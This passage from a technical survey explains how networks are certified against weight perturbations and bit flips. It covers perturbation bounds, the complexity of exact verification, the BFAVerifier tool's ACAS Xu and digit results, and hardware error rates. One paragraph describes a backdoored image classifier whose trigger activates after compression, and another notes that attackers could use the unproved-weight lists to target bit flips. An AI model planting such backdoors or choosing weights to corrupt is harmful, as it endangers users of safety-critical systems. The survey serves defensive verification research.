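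Tsai and colleagues show that the bound can be exact for some networks. In their example, the output weights must all be positive, each weight for one class must be larger than the corresponding weight for the other, and the rows of the middle layer must all have the same sum. Nothing in ordinary training makes weights meet these conditions.

The formula's advantage is that it takes little enough computation to use during training. Tsai and colleagues added it to the training loss of a four-layer digit classifier, together with a penalty on large weights. They then searched for harmful weight changes with 200 gradient steps. Across the range of change sizes they tried, the area under the classifier's accuracy curve was about twice that of the ordinary network. When they quantised the weights to two bits, the classifier lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary network. These tests cover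 only one search method and one kind of rounding, so they do not certify the trained network.

### The smallest change that alters an output

The work so far looks for a safe region around the weights. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, instead calculate the smallest change in one layer that produces a chosen set of scores. For a single input, the size of this change is

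$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \frac{\|\Delta h\|_2}{\|a\|_2}$$

$\Delta h$ is the change needed in the layer's sums, and $a$ again holds the incoming activations. Both are measured by Euclidean length. $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The formula requires that the layer's sums can be recovered from the scores, at least near the current values. A ReLU that is off loses the information needed for this, so Evans and Tanner tested the formula with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

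In an experiment on a five-layer network with four classes, one layer at a time was trained to change the label of a single input while moving the weights as little as possible. The smallest successful change was 0.110, against a predicted minimum of 0.104, and no successful change was smaller than the minimum predicted for its layer. However, the theorem concerns one chosen set of scores, and a smaller change might reach a different set with the same top-scoring class. The predicted minimum therefore measures sensitivity but does not by itself certify the label.

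Their other bound covers changes in any number of layers. If $L_\theta$ limits how fast the scores can change with the weights, then a changed label requires

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L_\theta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the original margin. For one image and a ResNet18 classifier, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated $L_\theta$ about 564, so any change smaller than 0.0032 should be safe. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed below this limit, and the label first changed at 17%. That looks close, but the weight change at 17% was 0.091, about 29 times the limit. Part of the gap arises because pruning doesn't move the weights in the most harmful direction.

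Evans and Tanner call the pruning limit a provable threshold under their assumptions. But they estimated $L_\theta$ from the slope at the original weights, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the region. A proof would need an upper limit on the slope throughout the region.

The paper also gives a security reason to want such proofs. Evans and Tanner trained an image classifier with a hidden trigger, a white square in the corner, that had little effect until someone compressed the classifier's last layer. The classifier gave the attacker's label to 10.1% of images with the square before compression and 96.2% afterwards, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 85%. A sound certificate whose weight region included the compressed weights would have ruled out this change for the inputs it covered.

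### Bit flips are too large and too few

In an eight-bit weight, a tolerance of four steps covers flips in only the three lowest bits. Covering a flip in the top bit would require letting every weight move up to 128 steps in either direction. The fault model would then include networks in which all the weights have changed sign, and almost no useful property holds for all of those networks.

Weng and colleagues certify tolerances that are mostly much smaller than this. If the weights of their digit classifier were stored as eight-bit integers covering the range from −1 to 1, the tolerance in the last layer would be just over one step, enough to cover a flip of the lowest bit. In layer 7 it would be about one four-thousandth of a step, too small to cover any flip.

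In the 32-bit floating-point format, many more flips change a weight only slightly. For a weight of 0.1, the last layer's tolerance covers flips in the lowest 21 fraction bits, and layer 7's tolerance covers flips in the lowest nine. Neither covers a flip in the sign bit or any exponent bit, and those flips pose most of the danger.

In the small network, all four hidden weights can move by up to four steps at once, and the margin stays at or above 0.023 throughout the input box. This interval certificate covers one flip in the three lower bits of each hidden weight, even if all four weights are affected together. It does not cover the layer's four sign-bit flips, although each is harmless on its own. The output weights can move by less than half a step, so their certificate covers no flips, even though 14 of the 16 are harmless. Interval certificates thus cover 12 of the network's 30 harmless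 flips.

The number of changed weights matters as much as the size of the change. If 50 equal activations enter the last layer, the formula of Tsai and colleagues implies that moving all the weights by $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead 100 times as much as moving one weight by $\varepsilon$. A certificate for all weights has to allow for that combined effect, even if the realistic fault is a single flip.

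Small tolerances suit analogue hardware much better. Some accelerators store each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, such as its electrical conductance, and multiply by passing a current through the cell. The cells differ slightly from one another and drift over time, so every weight has a small error at the same time. Rounding the weights also introduces small errors throughout the network.

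### Why an exact answer is harder than ordinary verification

The methods above are fast because they accept loose bounds. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) examines how hard it is to get an exact answer. He starts with networks of identity nodes, which output the sum of their weighted inputs. With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and a verifier can check it quickly by linear programming.

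Wurm proves that if each weight may lie anywhere in an interval, deciding whether some allowed weights and input can drive the outputs into a given unsafe region is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class contains the problems that can be restated as whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. ∃ℝ includes all of NP, which contains the same problem for ReLU networks with fixed weights, and researchers generally expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP.

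The product of an unknown weight and an unknown activation is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either unknown when the other is fixed, but not in the two together. Suppose the input is fixed at 1 and two weights $p$ and $q$ each lie between 1 and 2. One node computes $p$. The weight $q$ appears on two connections, so another node computes $q$ and a third computes $qp$. Let the unsafe region be the outputs where the first two nodes are equal and the third is 2. The only fault that reaches it is $p = q = \sqrt{2}$, which is irrational. If a mixed-integer linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a rational one, so it can't describe this set of faults exactly.

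Wurm uses the same arrangement to force two numbers to multiply to 1, and conditions on the outputs to force one number to be the sum of two others. Sums and reciprocals are enough to build more complicated polynomials. For example,

$$\frac{1}{x} - \frac{1}{x+1} = \frac{1}{x^2+x}$$

so a network can obtain $x^2 + x$ from $x$ and then subtract $x$ to get the square.

The theorem still holds for narrower intervals, even if no weight in a network of $P$ weights may move by more than $1/P^{c}$, for any fixed power $c$. More precise analogue devices would make faults less harmful but would not make the general problem easier to decide.

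The safety question is whether the outputs stay in a safe region for all allowed weights and inputs. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks, this question is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. His construction computes the absolute value of the error in each equation with two ReLU nodes, as in the sign-stripping network, and adds the results. The output is 0 exactly when all the equations hold, so it is always positive exactly when the equations have no solution.

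This rules out an obvious extension of existing verifiers, which is to take the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues and turn the weights into unknowns with upper and lower limits. The constraints would then be bilinear, and Wurm shows that no rewriting can give a mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size for every such problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP. He suggests methods from polynomial optimisation instead, including repeated splitting of the weight intervals, but unlike the mixed-integer approach, they are not complete. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so an incomplete method may still prove a useful tolerance for a particular network, as interval propagation did above.

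Wurm's paper is a preprint from September 2026. He says that he used a language model to help draft some of its arguments and that he checked every proof himself. The central construction is short enough for other specialists to check.

The theorem does not cover two cases that matter for bit flips. The first is a network in which each weight appears on only one connection, because the proof needs weights that are shared between connections. Convolutional layers share weights, but fully connected networks like those of ACAS Xu do not, and Wurm does not know whether the fault question is equally hard for them. He also leaves open the case where only one weight is inexact. If no path through the network uses that weight twice, the products that make the general problem hard do not arise. Wurm expects this case to be NP-hard but probably not ∃ℝ-hard.

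A bit flip is even simpler, because the changed weight can take only a few known values, and setting the weight to any one of them gives an ordinary verification problem.

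## Proving a property against every flip in one weight

Checking each single-bit flip separately would take 106,440 queries for one property of an ACAS Xu network with eight-bit weights. BFAVerifier, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, can cover the same flips with about a quarter as many queries. If it cannot prove the property for a weight's flips this way, it passes that weight to an exact solver.

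### The definition and the number of faults

The fault model allows up to $n$ flipped bits in each of up to $m$ parameters. A network is flip-tolerant for a property if the property holds for every input in the region and every set of weights that these faults can produce. Zhang and colleagues call this BFA-tolerance, after "bit-flip attack". The model includes the case of no flips, so a flip-tolerant network also satisfies the property with its original weights.

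In a network with $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits each, the number of faults that change exactly $m$ parameters is

$$\binom{K}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}\right)^{m}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the parameters, and the sum counts the ways to flip between one and $n$ bits of a single parameter. For an eight-bit parameter with up to four flips, the sum is 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162. The table compares the small four-bit network from earlier, which has 12 weights and biases, with an eight-bit ACAS Xu network.

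| Fault | Small network | ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, one bit | 48 | 106,440 |
| One parameter, up to two bits | 120 | 478,980 |
| One parameter, up to four bits | 180 | 2,155,410 |
| Two parameters, one bit in each | 1,056 | 5.7 billion |

BFAVerifier handles faults in one parameter, and its experiments allow up to one, two or four flipped bits.

### Covering many flips with one interval

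The tool replaces one parameter at a time with an interval that contains all its possible flipped values and leaves the others fixed.

Flipping one bit of the integer 85 gives 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. A single interval from −43 to 117 would contain 161 integers, most of which one flip cannot produce. BFAVerifier therefore splits the values by sign and treats −43 separately from the interval from 21 to 117.

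It then propagates bounds through the network with SymPoly, an extension of the earlier method DeepPoly. Like the method of Weng and colleagues, DeepPoly bounds each node's value between two linear functions. Substituting these functions backwards, layer by layer, gives bounds in terms of the inputs and preserves some of the cancellation that plain interval propagation misses.

SymPoly adds a rule for an uncertain weight $w$ between $w_l$ and $w_u$. Suppose the weight multiplies $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, and DeepPoly has found lines $a(t)$ below and $b(t)$ above the ReLU. Then

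$$
\begin{aligned}
w_l\,a(t) \le w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \le w_u\,b(t) &\quad \text{if } w_l \ge 0\\
w_l\,b(t) \le w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \le w_u\,a(t) &\quad \text{if } w_u \le 0\\
w_l\,b(t) \le w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \le w_u\,b(t) &\quad \text{if } w_l < 0 < w_u
\end{aligned}
$$

If the weight's sign is unknown, both bounds have to use the upper line, which makes them looser. Splitting by sign avoids this and also removes the impossible values between −43 and 21.

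If the bounds still don't prove the property, BFAVerifier cuts the interval at its midpoint and shrinks each half to the values that flips can produce. The interval from 21 to 117 becomes two, from 21 to 69 and from 81 to 117, since no single flip of 85 gives a value from 70 to 80. The tool can keep cutting until only single values remain, where SymPoly works like ordinary DeepPoly. If the proof fails even for a single value, the tool lists the parameter as unproved and moves on to the next.

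In the small network, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, two intervals are enough to cover every flip in each of eight parameters. For example, a flip can change the hidden weight 3 to 2, 1, 7 or −5. The interval from 1 to 7 leaves a margin of at least 0.103, and the second interval, which contains only −5, leaves at least 0.011. Sixteen queries therefore cover 32 flips. The other four parameters (the output weights 0 and −1 and the two output biases) stay on the list.

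### Why discrete flips suit a mixed-integer program

For the listed parameters, BFAVerifier builds one mixed-integer program. Each flipped value $w_i^j$ of a listed parameter $w_i$ gets a switch $\delta_i^j$ that is either 0 or 1, and exactly one switch in the whole program must be on:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \sum_j (w_i^j - w_i)\,\delta_i^j, \qquad \sum_{i,j} \delta_i^j = 1$$

The network's equations use $\tilde{w}_i$ in place of $w_i$, and further constraints require the input to lie in the region and the output to violate the property. The solver therefore searches for a fault and an input together. If it finds such a pair, the network is not flip-tolerant. If it proves that none exists, the network is flip-tolerant, because the bounds have already dealt with all the other parameters. The encoding of the small network has 16 switches, and one solution is to flip the sign bit of the output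 weight −1, with any input in the box.

The equations now contain products of a switch and an activation, both of which are unknown. Wurm's theorem shows how much harder such products can make the problem when weights vary continuously. A switch, however, has only two values, and this makes the product easy to remove. If the activation $h$ lies between 0 and $u$, four linear inequalities define $z = \delta h$:

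$$z \ge 0, \quad z \le u\,\delta, \quad z \le h, \quad z \ge h - u(1-\delta)$$

The inequalities force $z = 0$ when $\delta = 0$ and $z = h$ when $\delta = 1$. Tjeng and colleagues use very similar inequalities for the ReLU. The substitution also works if several weights have flipped, since each product is still a switch times a bounded signal. A mixed-integer program can therefore still handle two faults, although the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

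The search for a harmful fault is in NP, like the search for an ordinary counterexample. This is because a list of flipped bits and an input are short to write down, and anyone can check them by applying the flips and running the network.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. They place several copies of a network side by side and require only that at least one copy satisfies the property. Faults in $m$ parameters can't damage $m+1$ copies, so the property holds under all faults exactly when the original network satisfies it. Their printed proof uses $n+1$ copies, which is too few if $m$ exceeds $n$, but this is easy to correct. They call flip tolerance NP-complete, but strictly that term applies to deciding whether a harmful fault exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is in co-NP.

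The bounds keep the exact step manageable. If they leave 2% of the parameters in an ACAS Xu network unproved, the program has to cover 266 parameters and needs 43,092 switches to allow up to four flips in each. Without the bounds, it would need more than two million switches.

### The gain in speed

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain by comparing the bound step with running DeepPoly once for every possible fault. They used 28 quantised classifiers of handwritten digits and sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases per layer.

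| Bits per parameter | One query per fault | BFAVerifier's bound step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 GPU hours | 14.2 GPU hours |
| 8 | 488.2 GPU hours | 14.8 GPU hours |

The speed-up is about 5 times for four-bit parameters and 33 times for eight-bit ones. Nearly all of it comes from running fewer queries, because a SymPoly query takes about as long as a DeepPoly query. Averaged over the three limits on flipped bits, a four-bit parameter has about 10 possible faults and an eight-bit parameter has 69. If BFAVerifier needed exactly two queries per parameter, the speed-ups would be 5 and 34. Networks whose parameters have more bits would therefore gain more.

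Using intervals lost almost no precision. To two decimal places, BFAVerifier proved safe every parameter that the slower method did, and sometimes up to an additional 0.11% of parameters. Without the repeated halving, it would have missed up to 0.59% of parameters and saved less than an hour.

### Most ACAS Xu properties fail

Zhang and colleagues used aircraft networks to test whether a safety property that has been proved for a network can still be proved when bits may flip. DeepPoly could prove few of the ten standard properties on the original 45 networks, so they used retrained versions with the same architecture, eight-bit weights and an average accuracy of 86.6%. They found 55 pairs of a network and a property in which the property holds without flips. They tested each pair with up to one, two and four flips in one parameter, which made 165 tasks, each with a time limit of one hour.

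| Situation and required advice | Proved | Broken by a fault | Timed out | Parameters proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead: weak left | 0 | 24 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Intruder ahead: weak right | 1 | 26 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Intruder ahead: strong left | 0 | 23 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Intruder ahead: strong right | 0 | 27 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 0 | 20 | 1 | 98.0% |
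| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 13 | 13 | 16 | 99.5% |
| All tasks | 14 | 133 | 18 | |

BFAVerifier found a harmful fault in 133 tasks and proved flip tolerance in only 14. Thirteen of the 14 proofs concern a distant intruder. In a network with 13,305 parameters, even 99.9% in the last column leaves about 13 that the bounds could not prove safe, and if a flip in just one of them can violate the property, the network is not flip tolerant.

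One flipped bit was enough to cause most of these failures. Limits of two and four also allow faults with a single flipped bit, so a property that fails at a limit of one fails at all three limits. In the first and fourth rows, every network failed at every limit. The same reasoning, applied to the other rows for nearby intruders, shows that one flipped bit was enough in at least 38 of the 41 combinations.

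These failures may not endanger the aircraft. The rule that Katz and colleagues checked for an intruder straight ahead forbids only the advice "clear of conflict". Zhang and colleagues require one particular turn, so a network that outputs "strong left" instead of "weak left" violates the property. A flip also counts as a failure if it changes the advice for even one input in the region. The results show that certificates for these stricter properties rarely survive, but they don't show how often a flip would make the system miss an approaching aircraft.

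The bound step took about six minutes per task on one GPU, or roughly 13 milliseconds per query. The exact solver then needed between 4 and 45 seconds on average for the nearby intruders and almost four minutes for the distant ones, where most of the timeouts occurred. Without the repeated halving, 25 tasks would have timed out instead of 18.

### Handwritten digits

The digit classifiers gave more varied results. For each network, Zhang and colleagues chose 20 images and certified regions around them with radii of 0, 2 and 4, presumably in grey levels out of 255. At radius 0 the region is a single image. All the regions were robust before any flips.

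The small networks had six architectures, each with four-bit and eight-bit weights. The paper says that BFAVerifier verified the absence of successful attacks in all 2,160 tasks for these networks. This must mean that it reached a decision in each task, because the paper's own table lists 51 tasks as proved and 69 as broken for the eight-bit versions at radius 0 with one flip. The bound step proved 47 of the 51, and the exact solver proved the other four.

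Wider networks did not always do better. Of the six networks, the two with ten nodes per layer failed on all 20 images. The one with three layers of 30 passed on 11, and those with five layers of 30 or three layers of 50 passed on all 20. But the largest network, with five layers of 50, failed on all 20, although the bounds had proved 99.9% of its parameters safe.

At radius 0, exhaustive testing can settle the question without a verifier. The largest of these networks has about 52,460 parameters, so one can apply each of its roughly 420,000 single-bit flips in turn and run the network on the one image. This covers every case, so it is a proof, apart from differences in arithmetic. A region with a positive radius contains far too many images to test this way, but BFAVerifier can prove the property for the whole region.

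For that harder test, Zhang and colleagues ran the full method on two larger networks with 100 nodes per layer. One has three hidden layers and about 110,000 parameters, and the other has five hidden layers and about 130,000. The table combines results for both networks, both bit widths and all three limits on the number of flips.

| Radius | Tasks | Proved | Broken by a fault | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
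| 0 and 2 | 480 | 471 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

These networks tolerated nearly every allowed fault at the smaller radii. At radius 4, the tool ran out of time on more than a third of tasks. Longer runs of up to four hours solved some of these tasks, usually with a proof. The paper reports 360 solved tasks for the three-layer network, but 34 of these timed out, so the correct count is 326.

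The contrast with ACAS Xu probably comes partly from the size of the regions. Each digit region stays close to one image, which the network usually classifies with a clear margin. An ACAS Xu property covers a wide range of distances, angles and speeds, and whether a fault can break the property depends on the smallest margin in that range.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and narrower number formats tend to be more robust against flips. The comparison of sizes is uncertain because they also quantised the small and large networks differently. The evidence on number formats is mixed. Four-bit networks did slightly better in the full tests, but in the sampled test the bounds proved a slightly larger share of eight-bit parameters safe at every radius and limit. This is possibly because a flip in the top bit is slightly larger relative to the largest weight in the four-bit format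 (8 steps, when the largest weight is 7) than in the eight-bit format (128 steps, when the largest is 127).

Running time limits the method to networks not much larger than these. The bound step took about 12 minutes per task at radius 0 and 34 minutes at the larger radii. The speed test also included a network with 6.1 million parameters, but covered only a sample of them. At 34 minutes for about 120,000 parameters, checking all 6.1 million would take more than a day for one region, even if each query took no longer than in the smaller networks.

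### The list of unproved weights

Even when the proof fails, the bound step separates the parameters in which no allowed fault can break the property from those that might be vulnerable. For the ACAS Xu networks, an average of about 13 to 266 parameters might be vulnerable, depending on the property.

The list can include parameters that aren't vulnerable, because the bounds are not exact, but it can't omit any that are. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a fairly tight superset of the vulnerable parameters. The exact solver stops at the first harmful fault it finds, so an engineer who wants to know which of the listed parameters are really vulnerable has to run it separately for each.

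Each list applies to one region and one property. If a network has certificates for 20 images, a flip in one parameter may be harmless for 19 of them and harmful for the last, so the engineer has to combine all 20 lists. With such a list, an engineer could protect only the listed weights, but Zhang and colleagues also note that an attacker could use the tool to choose which bits to flip.

They found a larger share of unproved parameters in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks, and suggest that errors there spread further because later layers depend on the early ones. Looser bounds could also produce this pattern, and probably did in the layer-by-layer tolerances of Weng and colleagues.

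In the small digit networks, the unproved parameters clustered in the middle layers. At radius 0, first-layer weights that multiply black pixels cannot affect the output, because those pixels have the value 0. Most pixels in these images are black, and the first layer contains about 95% of the smallest network's parameters. This helps explain why the bounds proved 99.7% of that network's parameters safe even though the network failed on every image.

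### Faults outside the proof

The proof covers faults in one parameter at a time. A pair of flips can break a property even if each flip is harmless alone. In the small network, this happens with two hidden weights, −7 and −3. Flipping the sign bit turns −7 into 1 and −3 into 5. After either flip alone, hidden node 1 stays off and the margin doesn't change. After both, the node computes $0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is at least 0.54, and class 2 leads by at least 0.87 at every input in the box. BFAVerifier had correctly proved both weights safe against single flips, so protecting the four parameters on its list would not prevent this failure.

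SymPoly can handle several uncertain weights at once, but the main obstacle is the number of combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 88.5 million pairs of parameters. If each pair took as long as a single parameter does now, the bound step would take about 27 days per property instead of six minutes. Zhang and colleagues say that grouping many pairs into one query is a hard problem they have not yet solved.

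The fault model also excludes the stored scales. In the small network, flipping the sign bit of either layer's scale makes class 2 win everywhere in the box. This gap would be easy to close for networks that use one scale per layer. An ACAS Xu network of this kind has seven 32-bit scales, so checking all their single-bit flips would add 224 ordinary queries to the 26,610 or more that the bound step already runs.

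The experiments also leave out high-precision tensors, since the tested networks store their biases in as few bits as their weights. Zhang and colleagues say BFAVerifier can support mixed formats by adjusting the intervals, but a proof for a network with low-precision biases does not cover a deployed version with 32-bit biases.

Flips in activations or program code fall outside the proof too, because BFAVerifier analyses the original calculation with changed weights.

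Zhang and colleagues call the method sound and complete, but completeness applies only to activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. For the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, they use only the bound step, which proved 347 and 311 of 360 tasks in two networks and left the rest unresolved. The method could in principle handle convolutional networks, because one set of switches can control every copy of a shared filter weight. Zhang and colleagues expect much looser bounds there and report no tests.

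Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. The tested networks store integers but convert them to floating-point numbers before calculating. Zhang and colleagues switched on an option that accounts for rounding in the bound step, but the exact step uses a solver that itself computes in floating point and accepts tiny violations of its constraints. Szász and colleagues prove that, for interval analysis and its variants, even bounds that account for rounding can fail to cover the deployed program. A proof of flip tolerance can therefore fail for the same arithmetic reasons as an ordinary certificate, and it can do so for any of the faulty networks as well as the original.

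Verifying networks with floating-point weights remains future work. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can almost always break these networks, so attacks and tests are more informative than proofs. They are probably right about faults that may flip any bit. Exponent flips can produce huge values that would make the bounds useless and cause numerical trouble for the solver, and a linear program cannot represent infinity or NaN. A fault model that allows flips only in the fraction bits looks more promising, because those flips change a weight much less. The hardware would still have to protect the sign and exponent, which take up nine bits of each 32-bit weight.

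## From flip rates to the probability that a verified property holds

BFAVerifier found a harmful flip in most of the ACAS Xu tasks, but it also proved that, for every property, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average. The second result matters more for accidental flips, because they rarely hit one of the few harmful bits. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often flips happen and how long they last.

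### The bound

Suppose a network with a certificate runs for some period. Let $A$ be the event that a fault inside the fault model changes the stored weights and nothing corrects it, and $B$ the event that this fault breaks the property. Let $O$ be any fault outside the model, such as flips in two parameters at once or an error in a computation. If neither $A$ nor $O$ happens, the machine runs the verified network and the property holds. A violation therefore requires either $O$ or both $A$ and $B$, which gives

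$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(O)$$

This inequality needs no assumption that faults are independent. The assumptions come in when someone puts numbers into it.

If each of $N$ bits flips at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the expected number of flips in $T$ hours is $\lambda N T$. The probability of at least one flip is at most this number, so $P(A) \le \lambda N T$. If a flip is equally likely to hit any bit, and all parameters have the same width, then $P(B \mid A) \le 1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of parameters that a verifier has proved safe. If no parameters have been proved safe, this bound is 1. The true value is usually lower than the bound, because an unproved parameter may be harmless or have only one harmful bit.

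A violation here means some input in the region now gets a forbidden output. The system makes a mistake only if it receives such an input, so the bound is higher than the actual risk in operation.

### Error rates in the field

Engineers often state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures per billion device-hours. Few operators publish figures that convert directly into FIT.

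*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs logged 32 double-bit errors in graphics memory, in which two bits were wrong in a group that the error correction checks together. Over 17.4 million GPU-hours, this is about 1,840 FIT per GPU. The hardware repaired single-bit errors without logging them, so the count excludes them.

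Processors also make errors while computing. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. It gives no time period, so neither figure can be converted to a rate per hour.

Google's data is more detailed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that cause silent corruption. In checks on processors already known to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days of checking. For defective machine-learning accelerators running real training jobs, it was 916,000.

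*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta that give another estimate. In training runs on 16,000 GPUs, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent corruption in GPUs accounted for roughly 1.4% of the failures, or about one such failure per 3.2 million GPU-hours.

| Event | Data from | FIT per device |
|---|---|---|
| Double-bit memory error on a GPU | Cui and colleagues | 1,840 |
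| GPU memory error that the hardware could neither correct nor isolate | Cui and colleagues | 2.2 million, or about 22,000 without the worst GPU |
| Wrong output from a processor known to be defective | Mitra and colleagues | 820,000 |
| Wrong output, averaged over all processors | Mitra and colleagues | 820 |
| Training failure traced to silent corruption in a GPU | Zheng and colleagues | 315 |

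The rates in the table come from simple arithmetic on the published figures, except for Google's median of 820,000. They don't show the large differences between devices. One GPU produced 99% of the uncontained memory errors in Delta, so excluding it lowers the rate a hundredfold. The number of corrupting chips per million ranged from 318 to 1,857 across Google's 11 computing platforms.

All of these counts are also incomplete, because operators can count only the errors they notice. Mitra and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, since their tests don't exercise every circuit. Zheng and colleagues, who work with ByteDance's GPU clusters, found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. None of the figures directly measures how often a stored weight silently changes, which is the most important input to the bound.

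### One year of an ACAS Xu network

An ACAS Xu network with eight-bit weights takes up 106,440 bits. Suppose it runs for a year, or 8,760 hours, without anyone reloading the weights. The Delta rate can stand in for the unknown rate of uncorrected flips, although aircraft don't carry data-centre GPUs and the logged errors are double-bit ones.

If each GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory, or 320 billion bits, and errors are spread evenly over it, the expected number of errors in the network is $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$ a year. This is probably far too low for memory without error correction. A much more cautious assumption is that every error logged on a whole GPU occurs in this one network. That raises the rate per bit by a factor of three million, which leaves a margin for the missing single-bit flips and for the stronger cosmic radiation at flight altitude.

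| Assumed location of the errors | Expected errors per year | Bound if 98.0% of parameters are safe | Bound if 99.9% are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the GPU's memory | $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| All in the network | 0.016 | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |

These values cover only $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$. The proof covers one faulty parameter at a time, so two flips in different parameters belong to $P(O)$. If flips are independent, the probability of two or more is at most half the square of the expected number of flips. At 0.016 errors a year, this bound is $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is eight times the single-flip bound for a property with 99.9% safe parameters.

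A defective processor probably adds more. If the chip comes from a population like Google's, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it silently corrupts computations. Not every such defect would affect this network, but Google's count is a lower bound. Adding this chance to the cautious figures for a property with 98% safe parameters gives a total of about 0.0015. Proving the remaining 2% of parameters safe would lower that by only about a fifth.

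Better chips would help more. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to zero in chips for cars. At 100 per million, the contribution of defective processors would fall to 1 in 10,000. But Mitra and colleagues found about 5,000 defective chips per million of all kinds, at least ten times what the industry expects.

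### A model with billions of weights

Four billion eight-bit weights take up 32 billion bits, a tenth of the assumed GPU memory. If errors are spread evenly, the expected number of errors in one copy of the model is 0.0016 a year, about 300,000 times as many as in the small network. No verifier can yet show which parameters of such a model are safe, so $P(B \mid A)$ has to be set to 1, and the bound for stored weights is also 0.0016.

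A service that runs 10,000 copies would have about 16 errors a year on average. Reloading the weights limits how long each error lasts but doesn't reduce the number of errors. If the operator reloads correct weights every $\tau$ hours, a flip lasts $\tau/2$ hours on average. The chance that a given copy contains a flip at a random moment is therefore at most about $\lambda N \tau / 2$.

| Reload interval | Chance that one copy contains a flip | Expected number of affected copies out of 10,000 |
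|---|---|---|
| One year | $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 8.1 |
| One day | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.022 |
| One hour | $9.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0009 |

Checking the weights at the same intervals and reloading them only when they have changed gives the same reduction if the check catches every flip. If each check catches a flip with probability $c$, the flip lasts $\tau/2 + \tau(1-c)/c$ on average. With $c = 0.5$, this is three times as long as with a perfect check.

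Frequent reloading also keeps flips from accumulating. If the operator reloads at $m$ equal intervals a year, two independent flips are $m$ times less likely to fall in the same interval than in the same year. For the ACAS Xu network with 0.016 errors a year, daily reloading cuts the two-flip term from $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

The average duration can depend heavily on the few cases where recovery fails. Half of the uncontained memory errors in Delta lasted no more than 75 seconds, and 95% lasted less than six minutes. But the mean was more than 14 minutes, and one error continued for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. An operator who plans for hourly reloads but sometimes misses them for weeks should use the actual average duration in the formula.

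Researchers often test protections at much higher fault levels. In *NAPER*, Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025) consider devices such as outdoor cameras, where heat and radiation cause flips that build up over time. In their tests, they flip between one bit in ten million and one in 100,000. In the four-billion-weight model, even the lower level means 3,200 wrong bits. At the rate of double-bit errors in Delta, a copy of the model would take about two million years to accumulate that many. These experiments are useful stress tests, but their fault levels don't show how often flips occur in a data centre.

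The value of 1 for $P(B \mid A)$ is very pessimistic, and splitting the bits into groups can improve it. If group $k$ contains a share $f_k$ of the bits and a share $q_k$ of its flips breaks the property, then

$$P(B \mid A) = \sum_k f_k q_k$$

as long as all bits are equally likely to flip. High-precision tensors need their own group, because flips there do so much more damage. In the language models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, these tensors held less than 0.04% of the bits. Even if every flip there were harmful, that group would add only $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to the yearly risk for one copy of the four-billion-weight model. The eight-bit weights would add no more than that if fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of their flips were harmful, and testing can support a claim of that size.

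### What random tests can establish

Suppose a share $q$ of possible faults is harmful. The chance that $n$ random injections all turn out harmless is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 7,500 injections and no failures, the bound is 0.04%, which is low enough for the eight-bit weights above. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so this statistical certification is possible even for models that no verifier can handle.

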